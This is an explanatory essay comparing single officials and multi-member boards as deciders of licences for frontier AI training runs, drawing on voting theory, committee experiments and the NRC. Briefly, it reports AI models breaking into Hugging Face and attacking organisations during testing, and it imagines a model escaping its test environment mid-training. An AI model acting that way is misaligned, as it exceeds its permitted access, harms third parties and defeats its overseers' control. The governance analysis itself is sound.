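# One official or a board: who should decide licences for frontier AI training runs

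## What a training licence is and who could decide it

A training licence for frontier AI would be a government permission that a company must hold before it starts the computing job that produces a new, highly capable model. Airlines, banks, drug makers and power stations already need similar permissions. The idea became prominent for AI in 2023, but no government appears to have adopted it as a general requirement. Most writing on it covers whether to require licences and what to demand of applicants. Much less of it covers whether one official or several people voting should make the decision.

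*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the making of a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, into three stages. First, a developer gathers thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, either its own or a cloud company's. The second stage is the training run. The model starts as a structure full of random numbers and can do nothing useful. The chips adjust those numbers as they process an enormous body of data, until the model can write software or pass a bar exam. The last stage is deployment, when the developer opens the model to customers or posts it online for anyone to copy. Training can take several months, and laws usually measure its size by the number of arithmetic operations. A common threshold is 10^26 operations, about five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4, according to the estimate in *Domestic frontier AI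 regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), contains an early detailed version of the licensing proposal. It cites earlier calls for licensing, including statements at a US Senate hearing in May 2023. The paper lists 24 contributors from AI companies, universities and think tanks, who did not necessarily agree with every claim. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a developer should need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially another to develop one. They thought licensing made sense only for the riskiest activities and might be too heavy a burden for the models of 2023. OpenAI was openly calling for licences that year, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, and US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a bipartisan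 plan.

A licence to release a model works much like drug approval, because examiners can test the finished product before anyone sells it. An applicant for a training licence has no model to test, only a plan, some precautions and a forecast of what the model will be able to do. The forecast may be poor, since dangerous abilities can appear in training without warning. Anderljung and colleagues hoped that researchers might learn to predict such abilities from a model's data, algorithm and computing power. Until they can do that reliably, whoever decides on a training run must rely on a prediction, which leaves a lot more room for personal judgement than a test result does.

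The main reason to license training, rather than wait for the finished model, is that a model can do damage before its release. Thieves can steal it or an insider can leak it. Staff and paid testers use it for months beforehand, and some models never go on sale because the developer keeps them for its own research. Events in the summer of 2026 gave this argument some support. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Greek outlet Newsit reported both disclosures, citing Bloomberg, in *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. A licence for release alone does not cover a company's own tests, and a training licence would cover them only if it included conditions on internal testing.

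Governments require permission at this early stage in some fields, though less often than for products. In the US, builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate to fly them, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

The permissions can also be divided or combined in different ways. In Smith's example, Microsoft would get a licence for its data centre, OpenAI would get one to train there, and OpenAI would then apply for another to release the model. A single licence could cover all of this. Or the government could require a licence only for release and refuse it to any model whose training broke the rules. The regulator would then not have to rule on forecasts, but it could refuse only after the company had spent the money and any theft had happened. A government could also license the company instead of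 each run. The decider would then judge the organisation's general fitness and would make fewer decisions.

### One application, from filing to revocation

Suppose a company called Harrow wants to use 4 × 10^26 operations to train a model in a rented data centre, and the law requires a licence for training runs that use more than 10^26.

Someone must first count the operations used in a training run, and that takes judgement. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists several puzzles about what to include. If Harrow used an older model to generate training data, does that computing count? If a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, do the repeated operations count twice? Harrow's planned run exceeds the threshold whatever the answers, but a rival's run at 0.9 × 10^26 operations might fall above or below it depending on them. The official who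 writes the counting guidance therefore exercises discretion before any company files.

Harrow then submits a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Nuclear operators write them too. Belfield, who sketches how a duty to notify the government could grow into pre-approval, expects the document to cover the model's likely capabilities and risks, the security of the site, and the plans for testing. An official decides whether the submission is complete, and can delay a run for as long as a refusal would by repeatedly sending it back.

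Technical review comes next, when the regulator's own engineers or outside auditors decide which of Harrow's claims to question and how much to trust its tests. These technical judgements can also be policy choices, as security requirements show. The research organisation RAND has a five-level scale for protecting models, and Belfield noted in 2024 that no company met level three, at which defences would probably stop criminal gangs. A reviewer who had insisted on level four that year would have halted every frontier run in the country without anyone formally refusing a licence.

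Whoever decides on a licence can make two kinds of mistake: granting one that should have been refused, or refusing one that should have been granted. The phrase "acceptably safe" does not specify how many wrongful refusals to accept to avoid one wrongful grant, so the decider makes that choice, openly or not. Wrongful refusals are also harder to detect. A wrongful grant may end in a public disaster, but nobody can check the merits of a model that was never built.

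Harrow gets its licence, with conditions. It must test the model at set points during training, using the copies that developers save anyway, and it must let auditors see how the chips are being used. Deciding how bad a test result has to be before Harrow must stop also involves discretion. If the licence says only "serious concern", an inspector will decide months later whether a result is bad enough.

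If the regulator had refused, Harrow could have appealed to a tribunal or a court. The statute has to specify whether the appeal body can judge the safety question afresh or only check that the regulator followed the law. It also has to specify who may appeal. If only applicants can, appeals can correct wrongful refusals but not wrongful grants, because a successful applicant has no reason to appeal.

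In the third month, a test shows the model finding ways out of its test environment. An inspector issues an emergency order that stops the run at once, with a review to follow. The decider then hears Harrow's side and can either set new conditions or revoke the licence. In this case it revokes the licence. Under a scheme like Belfield's, Harrow would have faced a separate decision on whether it could release the model even if it had finished the run cleanly.

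### Who could decide

Anderljung and colleagues expressly took no position on which agency should enforce the rules. Smith went further and named candidates for the US: the Department of Commerce, which runs export controls on chips; the Department of Energy, with its national laboratories and its experience of nuclear secrets; or a new agency or independent commission. The choice of home goes some way towards settling the number of deciders, because a department answers to one secretary and a commission votes. The main arrangements are these:

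- A single head. The statute gives the power to one official, who may delegate it. In practice a deputy several levels down may decide the ordinary cases.
- A single head with an advisory committee. Outside experts discuss the application and vote, and the official may reject their advice. How much the committee matters depends a good deal on whether the official must explain a disagreement in public.
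- A panel for each case. Someone picks a small group, often three people, to decide one application. The person who does the picking then has a quiet influence over the result.
- A commission. Several members hold the power together and decide by vote. It needs a quorum, the number who must take part for a decision to be valid, and an approval threshold, the number of votes that a licence requires. A five-member commission with a quorum of three can survive two vacancies, but a third vacancy stops all licensing until someone fills a seat.
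- Two bodies that must both agree, say a safety regulator and a security agency. Either can block a run, and neither can license one alone.

These can be mixed. A commission might vote on the hardest applications, leave routine ones to a staff director, and let one person issue emergency orders because a vote would take too long. Smith thought speed might be the most important attribute in an AI regulator. That would seem to favour a single head, although a commission that delegates well could be faster than a single head with a backlog.

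The power to write the licensing criteria is separate from the power to apply them. Congress could set the criteria in a statute, a commission could vote on them, or the official who rules on applications could write them too. In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would give both powers to one new department, where the secretary's office alone would set the criteria, according to *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* (The News). An official who holds both powers can update the criteria quickly, which matters because they go out of date in a year or so. That official can also change the criteria to suit a pending applicant.

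A regulator is captured when it serves the industry, a single firm or a political patron instead of the public purpose in its statute. This can happen without bribery. Anderljung and colleagues worried mostly that a regulator without its own experts would have to rely on what the companies tell it. They suggested waiting periods before officials can take industry jobs, staff rotation and independent expertise. If a president can dismiss all five members of a board at will, that one patron may be enough to capture it, even though five people sound harder to capture than one. This is why many statutes have given commissioners removal protection, which allows dismissal only for stated causes such as neglect of duty.

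Removal protection reduces accountability. An accountable decider has to explain decisions and can face consequences for bad ones, such as losing office or losing in court. When a single head decides, everyone knows whom to blame, whereas commissioners can blame each other. But if commissioners publish their votes and dissents, outsiders learn more about the reasoning than they would from a lone official's signature.

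### Why some reject licensing

Some people think that nobody should have this power. They argue in part that rules written too early may be hard to update when the technology changes, and that big companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff that a new entrant can't. Supporters of licensing mostly agree that these are risks. Smith warned that overbroad rules could entrench a few powerful firms, and Anderljung and colleagues added that a clumsy regime might slow safety research. The Trump administration objects more broadly to burdensome AI regulation, and its Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, as The Standard reports in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

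Ball and Ramakrishnan object on more technical grounds to any rule triggered by the size of a training run. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that does better on many tasks when given more computing time to answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. The threshold can therefore miss capable models, and as computing gets cheaper it will also include models that are no longer near the frontier. They would have the law cover companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research, whatever the size of a particular run.

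This is a good argument against licensing each run by its operation count. It is a weaker argument against licensing in general, since a government could license the companies instead, an option the 2023 paper had already mentioned in a footnote. Someone would still have to decide which companies qualify.

### What is in force in December 2026

Neither the US nor the European Union requires developers to get a general permission to train a frontier model. CSIS compared nine frameworks up to June 2026, including US state laws and bills and the EU's code of practice. The recurring duties were to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. A developer can meet all four without asking permission to start training. California's law, in effect since January 2026, follows this pattern. Tam, in *United States*, describes the federal approach, which includes a June 2026 executive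 order on testing before release, as largely voluntary. However, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's framework for models a de facto licensing system.

The nearest thing to a training licence is an American export rule of 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows they will give companies linked to China, or to certain other countries, remote use of a very large amount of computing power. The rule also covers remote computing used to train models for those companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Because the requirement depends on who gets the computing power or the model, an American company training a model for its own use at home needs no such licence.

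The EU has a general power over the models themselves, but it is a power to intervene and does not require anyone to apply first. The AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive authority over providers of general-purpose models and tells it to entrust the work to its AI Office, under *Article 88*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it. The AI Office is part of the Commission, with no separate legal power of its own. It may evaluate a model after consulting a board of member-state representatives, and the Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access to the source code, under *Article 92* in the European Commission's text. The strongest measure is in *Article 93* of the same European Commission text: the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. "Request" is a mild word for this. Fines can reach 3 percent of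 worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Scientists have a formal role but no veto. A panel of 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model it suspects poses a concrete risk across the Union. *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, on the legal site Springlex, requires a simple majority of the members for an alert, which is 31 votes if all the seats are full. Under *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (Springlex, 2025), the AI Office then has two weeks to process the alert and may close the matter without acting. In the terms used above, the panel is an advisory committee that can issue alerts on its own initiative.

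The Commission's enforcement powers over these providers date only from 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Some concerned security and outside testing, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Newsit reports that the Commission is also considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins and could open them in December or January. Christoph doubts that the AI Office has enough staff for its job, and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

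## Theory and experiments on individual and group decisions

The usual reason for having a group make a decision is that it should make fewer mistakes than one person would. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet proved a version of this, known as the jury theorem. A licensing board would often break the theorem's assumptions, and the board's value depends largely on which ones it breaks.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

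Take a group that must choose between two options, one of them correct. Each member is right with the same probability p, which is above one half. The members' mistakes are also independent, so learning that one member is wrong gives no clue about the others. If an odd number n of members vote and the majority wins, the probability that the group is right is:

P(n) = the sum, for every j from (n + 1)/2 up to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

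Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n, so each term is the chance that exactly j members are right. Condorcet concluded that P(n) rises as the group grows and approaches certainty. If each member of a group of three is right 70% of the time, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five members, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, where more tosses make it less likely that most of them come up wrong.

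By the same formula, a majority is less accurate than its individual members if each is right less than half the time. If three people are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time. Officials can easily do better than chance on most decisions, but forecasting what a model that hasn't been trained yet will be able to do might be an exception in some years.

A board whose members differ in ability can also do worse than its best member. Suppose one expert is right 90% of the time, and a government adds two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time. The majority of the three is then right 79.2% of the time, less often than the expert alone. The colleagues help only if each is right more than 75% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this trade-off as a notorious issue in committee design. People who understand frontier training well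 are scarce, so a five-member AI commission could easily have one member who does and four who don't. But nobody may know in advance which member is the expert, which is also an argument against giving the decision to one person.

Finally, Condorcet's theorem applies only when one option is correct regardless of what the group decides. A licence decision includes the question of whether the training run will lead to a disaster, which has a correct answer even if nobody ever learns it. It also includes the question of whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is acceptable, which may not have one. A government might still want several people to answer the second question for reasons of fairness or legitimacy, but it can't use the theorem to justify that.

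### How many votes a licence should need

A licensing body can make two kinds of mistake, wrongful grants and wrongful refusals, which Condorcet counted the same. Changing the approval threshold shifts the balance between them. Suppose each member approves 20% of unsafe runs and rejects 20% of safe ones. If the members err independently, the results are as follows.

| Who decides | Unsafe runs licensed | Safe runs refused |
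|---|---|---|
| One person | 20% | 20% |
| Three, majority | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Three, all must approve | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Three, one approval is enough | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Five, majority | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Five, four must approve | 0.7% | 26.3% |

Under unanimity, a three-member board approves an unsafe run only if all three members err, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But it approves a safe run only 51.2% of the time, because all three members must judge it correctly. The five-member board in the last row, which tolerates one dissent, does better on both counts. A government that wants very few wrongful grants can therefore do better with a larger board that tolerates one dissent than with a small board in which everyone has a veto, provided it can find five competent people.

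Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out the best threshold k, the number of approvals required. Their formula is Condorcet's, except that the sum begins at k instead of at a bare majority. They weigh the two errors with a single number, β, which is the share of bad projects times the loss from each, divided by the share of good projects times the gain from each. The best k maximises the chance of approving a good project minus β times the chance of approving a bad one.

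If a board has three members who each err 20% of the time, majority rule is best when β is between 1/4 and 4, and unanimity is best above 4. If one application in ten is unsafe, β passes 4 once the harm from an unsafe run exceeds 36 times the benefit of a safe one. If only one in a hundred is unsafe, the harm has to exceed 396 times the benefit. Ratios that high are plausible for a catastrophe, since a frontier model might be worth billions of dollars and a bad enough accident could cost trillions.

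Once β passes 64, however, even three members who must all agree make too many mistakes, and the best policy is to refuse every applicant. Sah and Stiglitz excluded this case by assuming that some threshold would always be profitable. A regulator worried about extinction can't exclude it so easily. To avoid refusing everyone, it would have to add members, make each member more accurate, or attach conditions that reduce the harm from a mistake.

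Sah and Stiglitz also compared committees with hierarchies, where a project goes up to the next level only if the level below approves it. A single-head agency often works like this. If a staff reviewer, a deputy and the head can each stop an application, the agency has the same error rates as a three-member board that must be unanimous, even though only one person signs. It also does less work, because the staff reviewer stops most unsafe applications. Each unsafe application gets 1.24 readings on average, compared with three in a committee.

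The opposite arrangement, which they called a polyarchy, accepts a project as soon as anyone approves it. A licensing regime can unintentionally become a polyarchy if it lets applicants refile. If Harrow, the imaginary applicant of the previous section, could take a refused application to a new three-member panel, and then to another, its chance of getting an unsafe run licensed would rise from 10.4% to 28.1%. The draft AI laws that would send permits to randomly chosen panels need a rule against this.

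All of these figures assume that members vote the same way whatever the threshold, but they may not. Under unanimity, one member's approval matters only when everyone else approves. A doubtful member may reason that in this case the others must have seen something reassuring, and so vote yes. If all three reason like this, unanimity lets through more unsafe runs than the table shows. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, cite earlier work showing that unanimity makes it harder for a group to combine what its members know.

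### Members who read the same report

Independence is the assumption a licensing board is least likely to meet. The members would all read the same safety case, staff report and test results. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, all the members miss it. Secret ballots don't help, because the shared evidence makes the votes correlated even when no member influences another. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that decision-makers share evidence in this way on many expert panels and arguably in every courtroom.

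Suppose instead that the three members adopt the staff's conclusion, which is wrong 20% of the time, on half of all applications and judge the other half independently. Each member still errs 20% of the time, but the majority now errs 15.2% of the time instead of 10.4%, which halves the gain from having three people. Under a unanimity rule, the rate of wrongful grants rises much more, from 0.8% to 10.4%. Even if the members copy the staff on only one application in ten, that rate more than triples, to 2.7%. Unanimity was attractive because three people judging independently would rarely make the same mistake, but shared mistakes become common when they rely on the same report.

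Adding members to a board doesn't overcome misleading evidence. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "the group cannot beat the facts." Suppose the evidence is sound for 90% of applications, and each member judges those correctly 85% of the time. For the other 10% the evidence is misleading, and each member is right only 35% of the time. One official is then right 80% of the time overall, and a majority of three about 87%. As the board grows very large, its accuracy settles at about 90%, because it gets nearly every application right when the evidence is sound and nearly every one wrong when the evidence is misleading.

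For training licences, a second source of evidence may be more useful than a second voter. A single official with two testing teams that use different methods could make fewer catastrophic mistakes than five commissioners who share one team. A board can get some of the same benefit by recruiting people from different fields or by letting each member commission separate checks. Discussion gives every member more evidence, but it also makes their evidence more alike.

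### How many members a company must win over

The voting rule also affects how easily a company can capture the decision. If a licence needs k votes out of n, a company that wants one must win over k members, and a rival that wants to stop it must win over n − k + 1. Both numbers are one with a single decider, and two with three members and majority rule. If three members must be unanimous, the applicant needs all three but a rival needs only one, so this rule gives the most protection against capture by an applicant and the least against capture by a rival.

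A quorum rule can lower the number of votes needed to grant a licence without anyone noticing. If a five-member commission has a quorum of three and decides by a majority of those present, two members can grant a licence when two seats are empty.

Suppose a company has a 10% chance of winning over each official, and the chances are independent. It wins over a single decider 10% of the time, a majority of three 2.8% of the time and all three 0.1% of the time. If any one of three members can block a licence, a rival with the same 10% chance of winning over each member can block it 27.1% of the time.

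If one president appoints all three members, their chances of favouring the company are no longer independent. A president who is friendly to the company will pick three friendly members, and one who isn't will pick none. If the president is friendly 10% of the time, the company gets its way 10% of the time, whether it needs one vote, two or three, just as it would with a single decider. As with the power to dismiss members at will, the number of people who control the seats matters more than the number of seats. Staggered terms help a little. If one of five seats comes up each year, a new president needs three years to appoint a majority, provided nobody leaves early.

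The counting so far assumes that two members cost about twice as much to win over as one. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that they can cost almost nothing. In its example, three neighbours jointly own a field, and a developer wants to buy it on terms that would be terrible for all of them. The sale needs two votes. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the loss if that neighbour's vote turns out to be decisive. Each neighbour now does better by voting yes, because a vote that isn't decisive earns a penny without changing the outcome, and if the vote is decisive, the developer covers the loss. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer wins the vote for three pennies. A single owner with the same preferences would have demanded full compensation.

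The bribery scheme works for committees of any size and for any threshold short of unanimity. It is fairly fragile in other respects, because the briber must be able to see the votes and make believable promises, and members must be unable to make binding agreements with each other. It also fails if members face personal consequences for voting the wrong way, whatever the outcome. Dal Bó therefore thinks votes should be public when those consequences are the main thing keeping members honest, and secret when members mostly care about the decision itself.

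Louis-Sidois and Musolff removed the most artificial part, the promise that depends on how everybody else votes. In their example, each of three members has a private dislike of the proposal, between 0 and 1, and two votes are needed. A buyer who bribes only two members must pay each of them 1 to be sure of success, for a total of 2. Bribing all three costs just over 8/27 each, or about 0.89 in total, because each member is less likely to be decisive and so will sell a vote for less. By the same logic, a lone decider would cost 1, slightly more than the whole committee. A committee that must be unanimous costs the most to capture, because every vote is decisive if the others approve.

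These prices aren't literal, since an AI company is unlikely to pay commissioners cash for their votes, but the reasoning still applies. A commissioner who expects to lose 4–1 gives up little by voting with the company, and may be thinking about their next job. A company that can shape the staff report influences every member at once, however many votes a decision requires.

Instead of having a commission vote on a single file, governments can also divide the work among several regulators. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, modelled regulators who would collude with a firm if it paid them to. They found that splitting the tasks and the means of monitoring can limit each regulator's discretion to collude, and that competition between regulators can leave society better off. For a training run, one agency might check the computing logs and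 site security while another tested the model. Harrow would then have trouble hiding a problem by colluding with one agency, at least if the problem showed up in both agencies' records. The model is about monitoring a firm that has private information, which is quite close to the position of an AI developer. It doesn't cover the delay from requiring two agencies to sign off, or the chance that each will assume the other has checked.

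### Experiments with interest rates

The best-known experiments comparing one decider with several concern central banks, because many countries have moved interest-rate decisions from one person to a committee. Alan Blinder took up the question after serving as vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, where he found committees slow to change course. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, Blinder and Morgan (2000) had the same students decide alone and in groups of five, so differences in ability could not explain the results.

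In their first experiment, 100 people, mostly Princeton undergraduates, drew coloured balls from an electronic urn. The urn began half red and half blue, and at an unannounced point within the first ten draws it changed to 70% of one colour. The players had to guess which colour. They started with 40 points, gained 60 for the right answer, and lost one for each draw between the change and their guess. Each of the 20 groups played 60 rounds, 30 by majority rule and 30 under unanimity, and each player also played 30 rounds alone.

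In Blinder and Morgan's experiment, groups named the right colour 89.3% of the time and scored 86.8 on average, while individuals were right 84.3% of the time and scored 83.7. When Blinder and Morgan dropped the first ten rounds of each type to allow for learning, the gap in accuracy shrank to 2.9 percentage points but remained statistically significant.

The second experiment was closer to a central banker's job. Another 20 groups of five set the interest rate in a simulated economy for 20 quarters, trying to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%. A lasting shock hit at an unannounced time, hidden among smaller random ones. Groups scored 88.3 on average and individuals 85.3. Groups made their first rate change in the wrong direction 9.5% of the time, compared with 15.7% for individuals.

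These gains are well below what Condorcet's formula predicts. Individuals were right about 84.3% of the time in both experiments. A majority of five independent people with that accuracy would be right 97% of the time, but the actual groups were right 89.3% and 90.5% of the time. One likely reason is that the five students in a group all looked at the same balls or the same economic figures, as the members of a licensing board would all look at the same tests.

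Blinder and Morgan reported that groups were no slower than individuals, measuring speed by how much information each needed before acting. In the urn game, groups waited 6.60 draws after the change and individuals 6.40. In the interest-rate game, groups waited 2.30 quarters and individuals 2.45. Neither difference was statistically significant. They didn't record clock time, but were "quite certain" that groups took longer by that measure. Clock time matters to an applicant with thousands of rented chips standing idle. The experiments suggest that a commission need not ask for more tests than a single official would, but they didn't measure how long it takes to find a date when five commissioners can meet, or to negotiate the wording of a decision.

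Requiring unanimity made hardly any difference either. Groups that needed all five votes guessed the urn's colour correctly 89.5% of the time, against 89.2% under majority rule, and did so after slightly fewer draws. Once three or four students agreed, the rest usually agreed at once, and one group unanimously chose to decide by majority vote. This is some evidence that a formal veto has little effect if nobody wants to use it, though strangers playing for about $15 had little reason to hold out. It is weak evidence against the 48.8% in the table above, because disagreement in these games only meant that play continued, whereas on a licensing board that requires unanimity it means the licence is refused.

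Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees Versus Individuals*, ran a similar game for the Bank of England with 170 students at the London School of Economics, in 34 groups of five. The students played four rounds alone, eight as a committee and four more alone. In the committee rounds, each student voted at a separate computer, and the game applied the median vote. The score fell by 40 points for each percentage point by which inflation missed its target, with a matching penalty for output, so a very bad player could score far below zero.

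In an experiment by Lombardelli and colleagues in which players managed a simulated economy, committees scored 68 on average and individuals 41. Part of the gap came from inexperience, but committees were still well ahead of the 51 that individuals averaged in the last four rounds. A near-optimal rule based on full knowledge of the economy would have scored 85. Lombardelli and colleagues attributed part of the committees' advantage to the median vote, which cancels out the influence of a minority of bad players, and part to members learning from each other. Committees did not outperform the member who turned out to be best in the final rounds, but they did outperform the other four. That supports using a committee when nobody can identify the best player in advance.

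For rare catastrophes, the worst scores matter more than the average. Many individuals had negative scores, some hundreds of points below zero, while only one committee result stood out as negative, at −1.8. If a government's main fear is a single official who badly misunderstands how AI works, this is probably the most useful result in either paper.

Discussion didn't improve the committees' scores. Half of the committee rounds allowed discussion and half banned it, and the average scores were 67 with discussion and 69 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The students could see each other's votes and the results of every decision, so they may have had most of the information they needed without talking. Lombardelli and colleagues expected discussion to matter more in real policymaking. They did not test whether committees were slower, but they found that committees changed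 interest rates less aggressively than individuals did. Of the individuals, 92% were more active than the near-optimal rule, compared with only 9% of committees.

Blinder and Morgan replicated the main result in a later experiment, *Leadership in Groups*, and found that groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four. Groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one, so the experiment does not support the idea that a commission needs a strong chair to decide well.

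All of these games differ greatly from licensing because the players decided repeatedly and found out within minutes how they had done. A regulator might rule on a few dozen frontier runs a year and learn of a mistake only years later, if ever. Under those conditions, committees should keep the advantage that came from outvoting bad players, but they would probably lose some or all of the advantage that came from learning.

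### What colleagues do to a vote

Studies of judges are in some ways closer to licensing, because judges are professionals deciding real cases. US federal appeals courts usually assign a case to three judges, more or less at random, so researchers can compare how similar judges vote when they sit with different colleagues. Revesz (1997), in *Environmental Regulation, Ideology, and the D.C. Circuit*, found that the party of the presidents who had appointed a judge's colleagues predicted the judge's vote better than the party of the president who had appointed the judge. Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, found a similar pattern in many areas of law. Judges who sat with two appointees of the other party voted more like them, and judges who sat only with appointees of their own party voted more ideologically than usual. In abortion and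 death penalty cases, colleagues seemed to make little difference.

Judges on an appeals panel influence each other, so their three votes give less information than three independent opinions, and the outcome depends heavily on which judges are drawn. If randomly chosen panels decided AI permits, two identical applications could get different answers. Including one member with different views would probably make a panel more moderate, even if that member rarely dissented. But studies of these panels measure influence rather than accuracy, because there is usually no outside test of which judge was right. The cases also concern law and past events, so it is hard to know whether an engineer on a licensing panel would give way to colleagues about a test result as easily as a judge does about a statute.

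The tendency of like-minded judges to drift further in their own direction is an example of group polarisation. Lombardelli and colleagues summarise experiments by Stoner (1961) and Myers (1982) in which discussion pushed groups further towards the side that most members had favoured at the start. People produced more arguments for the majority's position, and some took increasingly strong versions of it to compare well with the others. The effect became known as the "risky shift" because Stoner's groups became readier to take risks, but on this account a cautious group should become more cautious. A board of AI enthusiasts might therefore license more unsafe runs than its members would have separately, and a board of worriers might refuse more safe ones.

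Stoner's participants bore none of the consequences of the choices they discussed, whereas commissioners would, at least to their reputations. Other work in the same summary dealt with more serious decisions. In a study of US foreign policy, Janis (1972) found that close-knit groups with a dominant leader could adopt positions that most members disagreed with, especially when short of time. An emergency order to stop a training run would be made under those conditions. Hall (1971) found that on complex tasks the best groups were often those that agreed least at the start. A simple precaution would be to have each member write down a provisional view before the first meeting.

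Sharing a decision can also make each person feel less responsible for it. In Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), students heard over an intercom someone apparently having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were. The experiment applies only loosely to licensing, because commissioners, unlike bystanders, have an assigned duty.

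However, voting creates a similar temptation. If two colleagues are each right 80% of the time, they agree 68% of the time, and then a third member's vote can't change the result, however carefully that member has read the file. If this leads all three to skim, and their individual error rate rises from 20% to about 29%, the majority does no better than one careful person. Requiring each member to sign a vote and give separate reasons would counter some of this. It would also give members a personal reason to refuse Dal Bó's cheap bribes, which fail when members have such a reason.

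## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission: five members deciding reactor licences

In the United States, a company that wants to build a nuclear power reactor needs a permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose members decide by vote. The permit is fairly similar to a training licence, because in both cases the regulator has to judge something that doesn't exist yet. Permission to run the reactor usually comes later and separately, as permission to release a model would. People have argued for nearly fifty years about whether one person should run the NRC instead.

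The NRC has up to five commissioners. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them for staggered five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. Three make a quorum, and a majority of those voting decides. The president also chooses the chairman from among them, who has extra powers but only one vote.

### How the NRC decides

In March 2024 TerraPower applied to build a reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, cooled by liquid sodium instead of water. The NRC's staff did most of the work, checking the application against the safety rules and assessing the environmental effects, and recommended a permit. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of part-time technical experts whose advice does not bind the commissioners, made its own assessment and also supported the permit.

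The law requires the commission to hold a hearing on every permit to build a power reactor, even when nobody objects. For Kemmerer, the commissioners held the hearing in writing, sending nine questions to the staff and the company. They asked, among other things, whether existing fire standards were adequate for a plant full of sodium, which reacts with air, water and concrete. The staff and the company both replied that the standards were adequate for a construction permit. The staff also proposed, as a condition of the permit, that the company report every year on its research into the equipment where sodium and molten salt might react. All five commissioners approved the permit on 4 March 2026.

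The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) explains that the commissioners ask whether the staff's review of the application was sufficient, rather than reviewing the application afresh. They won't "second-guess" the staff's technical findings unless the review is incomplete or badly explained. All five votes therefore rest largely on the staff's report, and an error in it could mislead every commissioner. The advisory committee provides a more independent check, although it too reads parts of the staff's evaluation.

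When somebody objects, the case goes to an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of three judges that usually combines legal and technical expertise. Objectors must show that the plant could harm them and must identify a specific fault in the application. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners. In 2026 a board allowed a local group, San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper, to challenge the Long Mott plant in Texas, and accepted two of the group's objections for hearing. The applicant appealed, but an NRC (2026) transcript shows that the commissioners voted 5–0 to dismiss the appeal as moot.

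### Three Mile Island and the case for one administrator

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost cooling water through a valve that had stuck open. The operators took more than two hours to realise what was happening, and part of the core melted. President Carter set up an inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. That autumn, the inquiry's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* recommended replacing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five members with a single administrator. The administrator would serve a long term that did not coincide with the president's, but the president could dismiss them at any time.

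The Kemeny Commission was "skeptical" that a collegial body could manage a crisis or even the agency, partly because the NRC's commissioners, the managers handling the accident and the people at the plant had communicated badly during the emergency. It also found that the NRC's commissioners were unsure what their job was. They had delegated most of their judging to an appeal board, and followed rules against private contact so strictly that they couldn't discuss licensing issues with some of their own key staff. The agency's offices rarely exchanged information. For example, people at several levels had noticed that one instrument reading could mislead operators, but nobody had resolved the problem before the accident. A member of the inquiry also complained, in Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, that collegial bodies delay while they search for the lowest common denominator.

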